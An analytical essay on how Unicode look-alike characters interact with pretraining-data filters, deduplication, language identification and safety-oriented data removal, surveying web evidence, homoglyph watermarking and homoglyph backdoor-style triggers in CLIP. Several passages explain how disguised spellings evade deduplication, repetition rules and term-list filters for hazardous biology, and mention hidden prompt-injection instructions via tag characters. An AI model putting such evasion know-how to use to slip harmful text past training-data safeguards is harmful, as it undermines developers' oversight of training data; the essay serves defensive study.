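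When look-alikes replace the letters a and o in a page, only about 2% of its five-word sequences stay the same, so FineWeb's deduplication will not match it to the plain page. Two copies with the same substitutions still match each other, so spammers cannot avoid deduplication by making the same substitutions in every copy.

FineWeb keeps one page at random from each group of pages it matches as duplicates. If a group consists of one plain page and one disguised copy, the disguised copy is as likely to stay as the plain page.

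Varying the look-alike letters also weakens the rules against repetition within a page. The Gopher rules discard a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates. A spammer who repeats one line 20 times can swap different letters in each repetition, and none will count as a duplicate. A line with ten replaceable letters, each with one look-alike, has 1,023 disguised spellings.

### Scores from trained models

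Language identification matters most because it removes the most text. In the FLUX test, it removed 81% of all tokens, mostly because they were not English. FineWeb and FLUX use fastText, a classifier whose language identification model uses short sequences of characters. Altering one word changes only a few of the thousands of sequences on the page, so the English score should barely change.

The heavily altered versions are harder to predict. About 40% of the three-character sequences in the a-o version contain a Cyrillic letter, and about 63% in the a-e-o version. Most of these mixed sequences are rare in every language, so they probably give weak evidence for any of them, while the unaltered sequences still match English. English may well remain the top guess, but the published rules don't show whether its score would stay above 0.65. C4 uses a different program, langdetect, with a threshold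 of 0.99, so a much smaller drop in the English score would put a page below it.

A disguised passage is also easier to hide in a long page of otherwise plain text. Gowtham and colleagues compared scoring a whole page at once with scoring each line and averaging. In their example, a page with 400 bytes of English and 600 bytes of French scored 0.70 as a whole but 0.38 when averaged by line. They chose whole-page scoring because it kept more text and produced slightly better models. A few disguised lines would presumably also lower a page's score less under this method.

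Perplexity should rise with every altered word, because the Wikipedia model has rarely seen such spellings. Even if one altered word took 30 extra bits to predict, the perplexity of a 1,000-word page would rise by only about 2%. Altering half of the words should push the page towards the worst-scoring third. Wenzek and colleagues found that this third also contains ordinary blog comments and specialist forums, so a developer who discards it loses much legitimate text.

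Quality classifiers come last in most recipes, and how they respond to look-alike text depends on what they learned. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. FLUX accepts a page if either of two fastText classifiers scores it highly enough. The settings listed for one of them cover words and word pairs, but not parts of words. If that classifier does ignore parts of words, a disguised obscenity is an unknown word to it and does little to lower the page's score.

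Neither score is meant to detect abuse. Some filtering pipelines add a toxicity score, including the one for Dolma, an open English corpus. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, uses a language model to judge both educational quality and toxicity after the simpler filters have run. A large model might recognize a disguised word from its context, but this too needs testing.

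### How much substitution gets a page discarded

The three versions suggest that light, targeted substitution defeats exact matching and passes the other rules, while heavy substitution tends to get the page discarded. The effect of light substitution follows directly from the rules, but it matters only when a filter uses a word list. FineWeb would accept the page even with the obscene word spelled normally, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic pages remain in the corpus.

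Word blocklists like C4's may be falling out of use. Gowtham and colleagues tried C4's list while developing their FLUX pipeline, then dropped it and added rules that remove individual lines instead of whole pages. The amount of text they kept rose from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens, and a small model trained on it scored slightly better on general benchmarks. They changed several rules at once, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from dropping the list. FLUX still checks web addresses for bad words, but none of its line rules checks for offensive language.

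The second half of the pattern is weaker because the stop-word rule depends on which letters change, not how many. Replacing every c, i, j, p, s, x and y with its Cyrillic look-alike changes about 20% of the letters, more than in the a-o version, yet seven of the eight stop words survive. Replacing any two of a, e and o leaves at least three stop words, while replacing all three leaves only one.

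The substitution must also be nearly complete for a page to fail Gopher's rule. If a program replaces each a, e and o with 90% probability, about six of the roughly 60 occurrences of "the" on a 1,000-word page will remain unchanged, along with a few of "to", "of" and "and". The page then passes Gopher's rule easily, although FLUX's 20% rule might still reject it.

Short pages are more likely to fail. Only about three quarters of 100-word pages contain "with" or "be", so roughly a quarter would fail if every "a" and "o" were replaced with a look-alike. A heading in decorative letters would not make a long page fail any of these rules, since ten unusual words in 1,000 hardly affect the ratios.

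A rule that checks scripts directly would respond more consistently to look-alike text. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a Pashto corpus built by discarding any page with fewer than 70% of its words in the Unicode ranges used for Pashto. Latin letters in a Pashto page would count against it. But those ranges also include Arabic and Persian letters, so the rule would miss look-alikes within the Arabic script. Similar rules could also remove legitimate text in languages whose writers mix scripts.

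A page that fails an English filter can still end up in training data. FLUX moves pages with a low English score to a multilingual collection, and FineWeb2 started from the pages that FineWeb's English filter had rejected. In FineWeb2, a different classifier, GlotLID, assigns each page a new language or one of several labels for noise. To pass, a disguised English page would then need two stop words from its new language. If GlotLID labelled the a-o version Russian, the English word "a", now written with a Cyrillic а, would match a common Russian word meaning "and" or "but". The page would still need one more match.

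Penedo and colleagues found many pages in the wrong language in their data for smaller languages, so they added a check that kept only pages with a word typical of the language or a web address that suggested that language. An English page disguised with look-alike characters would usually fail this check.

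## Look-alike text observed on the web

The published rules show what a filter does with a page of look-alike text, but how often it encounters one depends on how much such text the web contains. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. A short literature search found no count of confusables in Common Crawl or in any released pretraining corpus. The available numbers come from research on other subjects, such as Cherokee sentences, hate speech or phishing emails, and they depend heavily on how the researchers collected their text.

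### Decorated letters in a crawl of 100 billion documents

The largest observation is a by-product of an attempt to collect text in hundreds of languages. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes training a language identification model at Google and running a 224-language version of it on about 100 billion web documents. The model had a median F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.8 out of 100 on clean test text, but most of the collections it produced from the web were too noisy to use.

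Human raters checked a sample of web text that a language-identification model had labeled as Cherokee, and only 16% of the sentences were in Cherokee. A model can recognize Cherokee perfectly in clean test data because no other language uses its script. But several Cherokee letters look like Latin ones. For example, Ꭺ, which stands for the syllable "go", resembles a Latin A. People use such letters to give English and other languages an unusual look, and the model labeled the resulting text as Cherokee.

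Other languages attracted other kinds of odd text, and only some of it involved look-alikes:

| Language label | What the model had collected | Confusables? |
|---|---|---|
| Cherokee | Other languages decorated with Cherokee letters | Yes |
| Dogri | Text ornamented in the style of "Zalgo", which piles accents above and below the letters | No, the ornament is plain to see |
| Zhuang | German sentences with soft hyphens, which are usually invisible | No |
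| Aymara, Turkmen | Text typed for fonts that do not follow Unicode | No |
| Varhadi | Badly decoded PDF files | No |

It's tempting to conclude that decorated text must be common, since it swamped a whole language. The arithmetic points the other way. Caswell and colleagues give a formula for the precision of a crawl, meaning the share of the collected text that really is in the target language:

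precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Here x is the share of the web that is in the target language, r is the model's recall (the share of that text it finds) and f is its false positive rate (the share of all other text that it wrongly accepts). Their example is a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion, and a model with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%:

1. The model finds 99% of the 10,000 pages, which is 9,900.
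2. It also accepts 0.01% of the other 100 billion or so, which is 10 million.
3. Precision is therefore 9,900 out of about 10,010,000, or roughly 0.1%.

The same model could have 99% precision on a test set with equal amounts of each language. On the web, the target language is so rare that even a tiny error rate produces a thousand misidentified pages for every correct one.

The formula also works backwards. Suppose, for illustration, that Cherokee had those 10,000 pages. A collection that is 16% Cherokee would then contain about 52,000 wrong pages, or one in every two million pages on the web. Decorated text can therefore fill most of the Cherokee collection and still be extremely rare overall. The true number of Cherokee pages would change the result, but the 16% still wouldn't measure how common decorated text is.

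The other 84% isn't all decoration either. Caswell and colleagues used simple search patterns to count some kinds of noise, such as text with a space between every letter, which made up 72% of the collection labelled Lambadi. They did not count "creative use of Unicode", because that would have needed a specially built classifier. They used the same search patterns to check OSCAR, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, so that check doesn't cover look-alikes either.

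Their method probably missed a lot of decorated text too. Before anyone looked at the collections, a program labelled the language of every sentence in a document, took the most frequent label as the document's language and dropped all sentences with a different label. This step would have removed a single decorated heading from an otherwise plain English page. The decorated sentences that remained came from documents in which Cherokee was the most frequent label.

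Caswell and colleagues then tried several ways to clean the collections. The simplest kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words appeared on a list of known words in the language. For Cherokee, this raised precision from 16% to 95% but removed 87% of the text. A larger neural network, trained partly on the noisy crawl itself, reached only 47% precision because it failed to reject English sentences written in Cherokee letters. Exact matching helps here because look-alike text that fails to match the word list is removed, whereas the same failure would let it through a banned-word filter.

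The wrong-language pages in FineWeb2 show that the problem continued after the older language identification models. Penedo and colleagues did not report how many of those pages contained look-alikes.

### Tweets with disguised insults

The best-documented collection of deliberate look-alike text comes from Twitter. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023) started with the 41 English words that American college students had rated as the most offensive. They replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, which gave 247 disguised spellings. They searched Twitter for each spelling in December 2022, and 156 returned results. After removing duplicates, they had 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, the oldest from February 2009.

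The tweets contained far more unusual characters than the search required:

| Characters | Distinct | Occurrences | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic look-alikes of Latin letters | 27 | 1,264,406 | 83% |
| Other Cyrillic characters | 72 | 125,973 | 8% |
| Other characters, without emojis | 1,182 | 136,346 | 9% |
| Total | 1,281 | 1,526,725 | 100% |

The total of 1,281 covers every character that Cooper and colleagues classed as non-Latin, whether or not it stood in for a Latin letter, so it is not a count of confusables. The class includes í, which Unicode treats as Latin and which is common in Spanish and Czech. Some of their search terms also used loose matches, such as ц for u. Most readers would notice that substitution, so it is closer to leetspeak than to the swap of Cyrillic а for Latin a.

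The tweets contained about 17 look-alike characters each on average, although one was enough to match the search. Many writers evidently altered much more than the insult, perhaps by running the whole message through a converter. But the average may include both tweets altered throughout and tweets with only one altered letter.

Cyrillic е, о and а account for 60% of the Cyrillic look-alikes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that malicious users may prefer to replace vowels. A simpler explanation is that a, e and o are common letters. Ten Latin letters have a close lowercase double in the Cyrillic alphabets of Slavic languages (a, c, e, i, j, o, p, s, x and y), and a, e and o make up about 58% of the occurrences of those ten in ordinary English. Replacing all ten throughout a message would therefore produce close to the observed share. Cyrillic letters from other languages also include good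 doubles for d, h, q and w, and replacing those too would lower the share to about 46%. The cause makes little difference for corpus filters, since a page with all three vowels replaced throughout fails the Gopher stop-word rule.

Two annotators read a random sample of 700 tweets that contained one of 41 offensive words with a Cyrillic letter in it and were still on Twitter in December 2022. They classed 40.14% as hate speech, and 87.5% of those were misogynistic. The 40.14% is therefore not a rate for the web, or even for look-alike text on Twitter.

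The search collected only tweets that contained a disguised offensive word, so it is unsurprising that nearly 98% of the sample was offensive. It excluded tweets that used look-alikes for other purposes, such as decorating a birthday greeting with Cyrillic letters, unless they also contained one of those words. The share of hate speech among all tweets with look-alikes could therefore be far lower than 40%.

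Cooper and colleagues also did not count how many tweets existed, or how many used the same words in ordinary spelling, so their count can't be converted into a rate. The count is itself incomplete, because the search covered only words with a single Cyrillic letter. It would have missed a tweet in which the only insult had two letters replaced, or used Greek or mathematical letters. Tweets that Twitter had already deleted are missing as well.

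Disguised tweets can still be compared, very roughly, with openly spelled slurs. Cooper and colleagues cite Felmlee and colleagues (2020), who found an average of 419,000 slurs against women per day on Twitter. The 90,788 disguised tweets span almost 14 years, or about 18 per day. The two figures measure different things over different periods, and the gaps in the search could make the second much too low. But even if the search had found only one disguised tweet in a hundred, there would have been more than 200 openly spelled slurs for every disguised one. On this evidence, most abuse on Twitter was not disguised, and a corpus filter that handled only ordinary spelling would have caught most of the slurs.

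The collection also shows how a working language identifier labels disguised English, which the published filter rules could not. The annotators judged 92% of the sample to be in English, but Twitter's own system labeled only 21% as English, so it mislabeled at least 77% of the English tweets. It classed most of them as Czech, a language that uses no Cyrillic, and Cooper and colleagues don't explain why. Tweets are short, and Twitter's system differs from the classifiers that sort web pages, so the result doesn't carry over directly to FineWeb or C4. It does make it plausible that pages with heavy substitution often aren't labeled as English. A developer who kept only pages labeled as English would then discard the abuse, along with any harmless text in the same style.

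### Styled letters in brand posts

Look-alikes also occur in text that isn't meant to deceive. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) examined all 6,163 Instagram posts that 13 fashion brands published in 2022, which contained 199,666 tokens. Tokens here are words and similar units, including emojis, not the units in a language model's vocabulary. The posts contained 899 homoglyphs, about one for every 220 tokens.

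Di Cristofaro uses "homoglyph" for something different from what Cooper and colleagues collected. Di Cristofaro's count covers text that NFKC changes, such as words in mathematical bold letters, and deliberately leaves out Unicode's list of confusables, on the grounds that they depend on the font and affect only the human eye. That reasoning suits a linguist who wants to merge variants of the same letter, but it is less suitable for filtering, where the best-known problem is a Cyrillic а in place of a Latin a.

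Di Cristofaro lists the non-Latin scripts in the posts as Braille, Chinese characters and the two Japanese syllabaries, but not Cyrillic or Greek. The 13 commercial accounts therefore appear to have used no Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes in a year. This makes sense, since a clothing brand has no reason to hide its words from software, though it does have a reason to want bold type, which Instagram doesn't offer as a formatting option.

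One brand, Forever 21, accounts for 765 of the 899 cases. About one token in 34 in its posts was a homoglyph, compared with one in 1,300 for the other 12 brands combined. DKNY had none. Di Cristofaro drew the brands at random from a list of 102, and a draw without Forever 21 would have given a rate about six times lower. The sample contains nearly 200,000 tokens, but they reflect the habits of only 13 social media teams, so the effective sample size for estimating how common styled letters are is closer to 13.

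Di Cristofaro's main subject is what such characters do to word counts. Linguists usually count words with ready-made programs, and the study tested three popular ones, AntConc, LancsBox X and Sketch Engine. The errors come in several forms:

- **Split counts.** The brand name Chloé appeared 256 times with é as one code point and 11 times with e and a separate accent. AntConc and LancsBox X listed these as two different words, so a search for the usual form missed 4% of the mentions.
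- **Missed letters.** Neither program finds the ligature ﬁ in a search for f and i, and both count 18 variants of each capital letter as 18 separate items.
- **Partial normalization.** Sketch Engine applies NFKC, but skips some characters in the less common Latin blocks. It also fails to divide a word again after normalizing it. When "PRESIDENT'S" appeared in styled capitals, the program did not add it to the counts for "president" and the possessive ending, as it would have done for the plain word.
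- **Settings.** In a test file of 8,160 different characters, AntConc recognized about 2,500 items with its default settings and about 7,500 with all the relevant options switched on.

The errors barely change the totals in this small corpus. They matter more for anyone using existing word-frequency lists to estimate how much look-alike text a corpus contains. Depending on the program and its settings, a list may show a disguised word as a separate rare word, count it as the plain word, or omit it.

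### Mixed scripts by accident

Some mixed-script words are mistakes. The blog BASHing data (2021) describes species lists from Russia in which scientific names mixed Latin and Cyrillic letters. For example, the name of the earthworm *Aporrectodea caliginosa* contained a Cyrillic с. Someone probably typed it while briefly using a Russian keyboard layout and didn't notice, because the Latin and Cyrillic letters share a key and look the same.

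Wikipedia evidently has enough of these errors to affect its search. The Wikimedia Phabricator task *Expand homoglyph normalization to more scripts (esp. Greek)* describes an existing feature that treats Cyrillic and Latin look-alikes as equivalent, and proposes doing the same for Greek. It calls Cyrillic and Latin the most common mixture, with "plenty" of cases involving Greek, but gives no counts. Wikipedia is a standard source of pretraining data and allows little spam or abuse, so much of the look-alike text that models learn from it is probably accidental.

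In other cases, writers use a look-alike because their keyboard lacks the correct letter. Caswell and colleagues mention Latin W in place of a Cyrillic letter of the same shape, and their Chechen training data had the digit 1 in place of the letter palochka.

### Text disguised from scrapers and email filters

A newer use of look-alikes is to keep text away from AI companies. RMIT, an Australian university, promises that its tool Sans AI produces text that people can read but machines can't. In *Sans AI*, MacWright (2026) analyzed the tool's output in December 2026. RMIT presents the tool as a font, but it comes as a browser extension with settings for social media, web pages and PDF files.

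The "Social" setting replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes and stores the letters in reverse, with direction controls that make a browser display them in the right order. "Okay" is stored as "yakO", with Cyrillic letters for some of the Latin ones. The setting also scatters invisible characters between the letters. It uses no special font, whereas the "Web" setting writes the text in private-use characters, code points to which Unicode assigns no meaning, and supplies a font that draws each of them as a normal letter. The "Web" setting also adds a hidden instruction to AI systems, in plain English, not to read the text.

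MacWright regards the "Social" tricks as well known and thinks that they "probably mildly confuse scrapers". They would have a stronger effect on the filters in published recipes. The tool replaces i as well as a, e and o, so none of the eight Gopher stop words survives, even before the reversal. A page written entirely this way would fail the stop-word rule and stay out of the corpus. The "Web" output should fail Gopher's rule about letters once it makes up more than a fifth of a page's words, because private-use characters are not letters. In both cases the filter would reject the page as low-quality text, as its author wants, whether or not a language model could have deciphered it. A single disguised post in a long thread of ordinary comments would still get through.

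This protection also harms blind readers, because screen readers, the programs that read a page aloud, work from the stored characters, as scrapers do. MacWright points out that look-alikes often break screen readers, and that both settings make a text inaccessible to people who depend on them. The same objection applies to the imitation bold and italics that MacWright finds "everywhere" on LinkedIn. That is an impression, not a count, but like the Instagram data, it suggests that decoration is a common reason for look-alike text on commercial social media. Sans AI is too new for its effect on the web to be visible.

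Senders of fraudulent email have a stronger motive to defeat filters, and the numbers are much larger there. In September, Microsoft (2026) published Kochavi and Wolstencroft's *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, an account of one campaign. The emails offered business loans, and the senders split words such as "funding" with an invisible character so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. The campaign did not use confusables, since every visible letter was an ordinary Latin one and the added character came from the tag block, a set of invisible code points that Unicode originally intended for marking the language of a text. Microsoft mentions look-alike letters only as an older trick with the same purpose.

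The case is still useful because it includes daily counts of a disguise in actual use. Microsoft had written a search for tag characters to find hidden instructions to AI systems. The search matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on February 26, fell to almost nothing every weekend, and dropped sharply after May 15. About 96% of the matching messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names, which Microsoft attributes to this one campaign.

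Disguising the text with tag characters seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filters. Checks that did not depend on noticing those characters, such as the reputation of the sender and of the linked addresses, flagged over 99% of the messages. That figure comes from Microsoft, which sells the filter, and it doesn't show how well a filter that relied on words alone would have done. Corpus filters are closer to a words-only filter. Some block web addresses, but they generally have no record of an author's past behaviour.

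### Why a rate for the web is hard to obtain

The campaign also shows how unstable any rate would be. Email surveys on February 8 and February 9 would have found rates that differed by a factor of about 60 because one sender changed its method. Forever 21 had a similar effect on the Instagram sample. Look-alike and invisible characters seem to come in bursts from a few prolific sources, so a survey's average doesn't mean much unless it covers many independent sites and several dates, however many words it includes.

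Most of the samples also come from sources that public crawlers cover poorly. Much of what people post on Instagram, LinkedIn and Twitter is behind a login, and private email is not on the web. Only Caswell and colleagues worked with a general crawl, and they did not count look-alikes.

A program could count look-alike words in a random sample of Common Crawl pages. It would record every word with letters from two scripts, every word in mathematical or full-width letters, and every word whose skeleton matches a common English word but whose stored spelling does not. The last test is needed to catch look-alikes written entirely in another script, such as the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре".

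Matches are hard to interpret because even a low false-positive rate can produce more harmless matches than disguised words. Suppose that one word in a million is disguised, and that the program finds every such word but also flags one harmless word in 100,000. Only about 9% of its matches would then be disguised words. The rest would include "μm" for micrometre, typed with a Greek letter, and the Russian word "сор" (litter), which has the same skeleton as the English "cop". Microsoft had this problem on a small scale when the first version of its search kept flagging harmless emails that contained the England, Scotland or Wales flag emojis, because Unicode builds them from tag characters.

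People would therefore have to read a sample of the matches and sort them by purpose, as the annotators did for the 700 tweets. They would also need to compare the same pages in the raw crawl and the released corpus. Filtering makes the text a model learns from differ from what people write, in ways that depend on which letters the writers replaced.

Until someone does this, the samples are good evidence only that look-alike text exists in several quite different forms, and that Cyrillic е, о and а dominate in disguised English insults on Twitter. They don't support claims that a given share of web text or training data contains confusables, or that most such text is abusive.

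## What models learn from look-alike text in training

Disguised text that gets past the filters matters for safety only if models learn from it. The direct way to test this is to vary the spelling of the training text, train a model on each version and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, and the most careful of them were studying copyright. Several other groups have removed harmful text from training data and measured what the model lost, but they did not study spelling.

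### Spelling as a hidden mark

Wei and colleagues, who gave the "I have a dream" example, wanted authors to be able to prove that a company had trained a language model on their work. An author would publish documents with some letters replaced by look-alikes in a secret random pattern. Readers would not notice the replacements, but a model trained on the documents should predict text in that pattern a little better than text in any other.

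The test uses the model's loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The procedure is:

1. The author draws a random pattern of substitutions, applies it to the documents and publishes them.
2. When a suspect model appears, the author measures its loss on the published version.
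3. The author applies many other random patterns to the same documents and measures the loss on each of these unpublished versions.
4. The p-value is the share of unpublished versions with a lower loss than the published one. If it falls below a chosen threshold, such as 5%, the author concludes that the model trained on the documents.

A model that never trained on the documents cannot distinguish the secret pattern from the others, so the threshold also limits the rate of false accusations. The test is useful here too because every version contains the same words, so any difference in loss comes from the spelling.

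Often the published version had the lowest loss of all, and the p-value could not show by how much. Wei and colleagues therefore report a Z-score:

Z = (loss on the published version − mean loss on the unpublished versions) / standard deviation of the losses on the unpublished versions

Suppose the unpublished versions have a mean loss of 5.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the published version has a loss of 4.80. The Z-score is then −4. A Z-score of −2 corresponds to a p-value of about 5%, and Wei and colleagues consider −4 strong enough for most people who run many such tests at once.

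The substitution list covers 28 capital and small letters and includes only look-alikes that match the Latin letter exactly in both Arial and Consolas. The experiments tested two ways of applying it. The global variant uses one coin toss per letter to decide whether to replace that letter everywhere or nowhere, which gives about 268 million possible patterns. The word-level variant uses separate coin tosses for the replaceable letters in each distinct word, so every "have" might get a Cyrillic а while every "that" keeps its Latin one. A collection of 256 documents had roughly 118,000 distinct words with an average of 2.5 replaceable letters each, or about 295,000 coin tosses.

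For the main experiments, Wei and colleagues trained small models of 70 million parameters on the first 100 million tokens of the Pile, an open, mostly English corpus. Each model went through the data once. They marked as many as 256 documents and averaged the results over five runs.

The models learned the marks. The word-level variant was clearly stronger than the global one, and nearly as strong as a string of 20 random characters added to the end of each document. This is good evidence that a small model learns unusual spellings from a few hundred documents. It doesn't show that the model treats "hаve" as the same word as "have", because a model could learn that a certain Cyrillic letter tends to follow a certain fragment without connecting the result to the ordinary word.

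### Many writers with different disguises

The marks became weaker when several authors used the same method, each with a secret pattern and 256 documents of their own. The models had become better at predicting disguised spellings in general, so the loss on the unpublished versions fell and the published version no longer stood out. This is a defect for copyright owners, but it may be the most informative result for anyone interested in web text.

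Wei and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible disguises for each word. With enough authors, most disguises turn up somewhere in the training data. Random strings did not interfere with each other because far more of them are possible. The test can't distinguish a model that has memorized each spelling from one that has learned a rule such as "Cyrillic а can stand for a". Either would help a model process disguised text, but only the rule would help with a spelling absent from training.

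Web text is more like the many-author case than the single-author case, since spammers, people decorating their text and careless typists all choose their letters differently. Large models have probably learned many common look-alike substitutions this way, but that is an extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller.

The scaling tests used 256 marked documents and a growing amount of other text, up to 12 billion tokens. As the other text grew, the marks faded in the 70-million-parameter model, whose loss on the published version rose, but remained strong in a 410-million-parameter model. More training data lowered the larger model's loss on both the published and unpublished versions, so it improved even on patterns it had never trained on. In these tests, look-alike marks were generally weaker than random strings.

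In the same study, Wei and colleagues also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times in its training data. Hashes are random-looking strings that programmers use as fingerprints for files, and these happened to appear in posts on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The result confirms that a very large model memorizes random strings, but nobody has run the equivalent test for look-alikes at that size, so 90 can't be taken as the number of disguised documents that a large model needs.

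### Whether the marks would reach a model

Wei and colleagues inserted the marks directly into the training data and assumed that cleaning would leave them alone. The Gopher stop-word rule provides a rough check of that assumption. In the global variant, there is a one-in-eight chance that a, e and o all change, which makes a page fail the rule. In the word-level variant, a long page fails about one time in 20. The pattern is the same throughout a collection, so an unlucky author would lose all the documents at once. Language identification could remove many more documents.

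Later work on such marks has left the question open. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested which marks survive the removal of duplicates, but did not include look-alikes. They also began by deleting non-English characters from their data, which would turn a marked "hаve" into "hve", a visible misspelling. They then built a filter to find word sequences with an unusual combination of frequency and loss. It easily found the random strings, and would probably find heavily disguised text too.

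Some evidence suggests that ordinary cleaning is less thorough. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tests several common cleaning pipelines on text with invisible characters. The Pile's pipeline removed only seven kinds of these characters, and the others removed none. Invisible characters aren't look-alikes, but a pipeline that keeps them is unlikely to convert look-alikes.

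### Foreign letters as cultural cues

Models can also associate a look-alike with the culture that uses its script. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, changed single letters in prompts for the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek Α, DALL-E 2 produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the o in "of" with a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike changed the faces, clothes and jewellery to match stereotypes of that culture. The altered words, "a" and "of", contribute almost nothing to the picture's content.

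To measure how look-alike letters affect generated images, Struppek and colleagues added five look-alikes of the letter o to 30 prompts as an extra word, as in "A small ο town". A separate model scored how well each image matched a given culture. All five letters shifted the images. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean letter had a strong effect on people, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. Because the letters stood alone, the results apply better to stray letters than to words in which a look-alike replaces a normal letter.

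The researchers traced the effect to CLIP, the component that converts the prompt into numbers for the image generator. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP's numbers for single letters cluster by script, and each of the five scripts was significantly associated with its culture in a statistical test. The same test showed no significant associations in a version of CLIP trained on a hundred languages.

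Web captions are a plausible explanation. In a mostly English collection, a Greek letter tends to appear when the picture has something to do with Greece, so the letter becomes a clue to the content. In a multilingual collection, Greek letters appear in captions for all kinds of pictures. Struppek and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, because they varied only the prompts, and the two encoders they compared may differ in other ways. Confirming it would require training the same encoder with and without the foreign letters. Text models may have similar associations. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports that chat models often switched language after look-alike prompts.

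Their remedy, "homoglyph unlearning", is itself a training experiment with look-alike text. It starts with two identical copies of the encoder, one of which stays fixed. Training adjusts the other copy towards two goals:

- For an ordinary prompt, it should give the same output as the fixed copy.
- For a prompt with a look-alike in place of one o, it should give the output that the fixed copy gives for the plain prompt.

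Training for 500 steps, with 64,000 altered prompts for each of the five look-alikes, removed nearly all of the cultural shift. Image quality hardly changed, with a standard measure of image error rising from 17.05 to 17.22 (lower is better). The method draws on backdoor research, in which a model trained on poisoned data behaves normally until a hidden trigger, such as a look-alike letter, appears.

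An encoder can learn with little training that a Greek ο means o, at least when the training procedure supplies the plain version as the target. In ordinary pretraining, a forum post disguised with look-alike letters comes without its plain version, so the model has to work out the connection from context. Training with plain targets also covers only the letters chosen for it, and Struppek and colleagues tried only five.

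They considered blocking non-Latin letters in prompts or converting them to Latin ones, but this would stop users from writing names and places in their own script. They also considered training on many languages from the start, which looks promising given the multilingual result. They question whether the effect is always a fault, since the models favour Western images by default and a user could add a non-Latin letter on purpose to get other kinds of images.

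### Removing harmful text before pretraining

A separate line of research removes whole subjects from the training data. Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, and anyone who can download the model can undo the refusals with some further training. A model that never learned the dangerous material should be harder to misuse. The largest public test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), removed biology relevant to weapons. Smaller studies use harmless subjects as stand-ins. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed Spanish and general biology, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine.

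| Study | Largest model | Filter | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | List of 6,178 terms, with or without a classifier | Accuracy on one test of hazardous biology fell from 36% to between 24% and 27%, about the level of guessing |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia's topic labels | The model needed 85 to 92 million tokens of retraining to regain the biology, against 13 million when the removal came after pretraining |
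| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Classifier for documents or single tokens | An unfiltered model did as well in medicine with 1/30 of the computation (documents) or 1/7,000 (tokens) |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Classifier for documents, plus training against some of the removed text | The model needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to catch up in medicine, against 0.1 million with filtering alone |

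The retraining figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared across rows. Within each study, though, filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge and did little damage to other knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining on the removed subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

None of the four groups mentions Unicode normalization when describing its filter, and none appears to have estimated how much disguised text got through. The omission matters most for O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter first searches for exact terms and keeps any page with fewer than two listed terms without further checks. In the two-stage version, a classifier reviews only the pages the term list flagged, so it can't catch a disguised page the list missed.

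A single accidental look-alike would rarely matter, since a scientific paper on the subject is likely to contain many of the terms. Someone would have to disguise nearly all of them to get the paper past the filter. A page with that many substitutions might also have failed the earlier filters used to build DCLM, the English web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues started from.

The term list reportedly finds 98% of relevant documents. That is a fair estimate for normally spelled papers, but it doesn't measure how well the list catches look-alike text. The test documents were scientific papers, rewritten versions of papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so they could not have included a disguised web page that the list had missed.

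Normalization would need some care here because several terms on the list legitimately mix scripts. "Interleukin 1β" contains a Greek letter, but it is easy to type the German ß instead, and a page with that mistake won't match. Unicode's confusables table also treats the Greek α as a look-alike of the Latin a. If a developer converted the web pages to skeletons but left the term list unchanged, the filter would miss correctly spelled terms that contain α.

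### What missed text does to a model

To measure the effect of imperfect filtering, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to keep the models from learning Spanish and varied the share of Spanish text that the filter missed. The models learned a good deal of Spanish even when that share was small. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models will need more accurate filters, citing evidence that the number of harmful documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow.

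One method reserves a small part of the network for an unwanted subject and deletes that part after training. Text labelled as being on that subject can change only the reserved part, and most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject ends up there too. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted subject, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, but the finished model had learned only as much as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. This could be a useful defence against text that filters miss, provided that the network handles disguised text much like plain text on the same subject, which nobody has tested.

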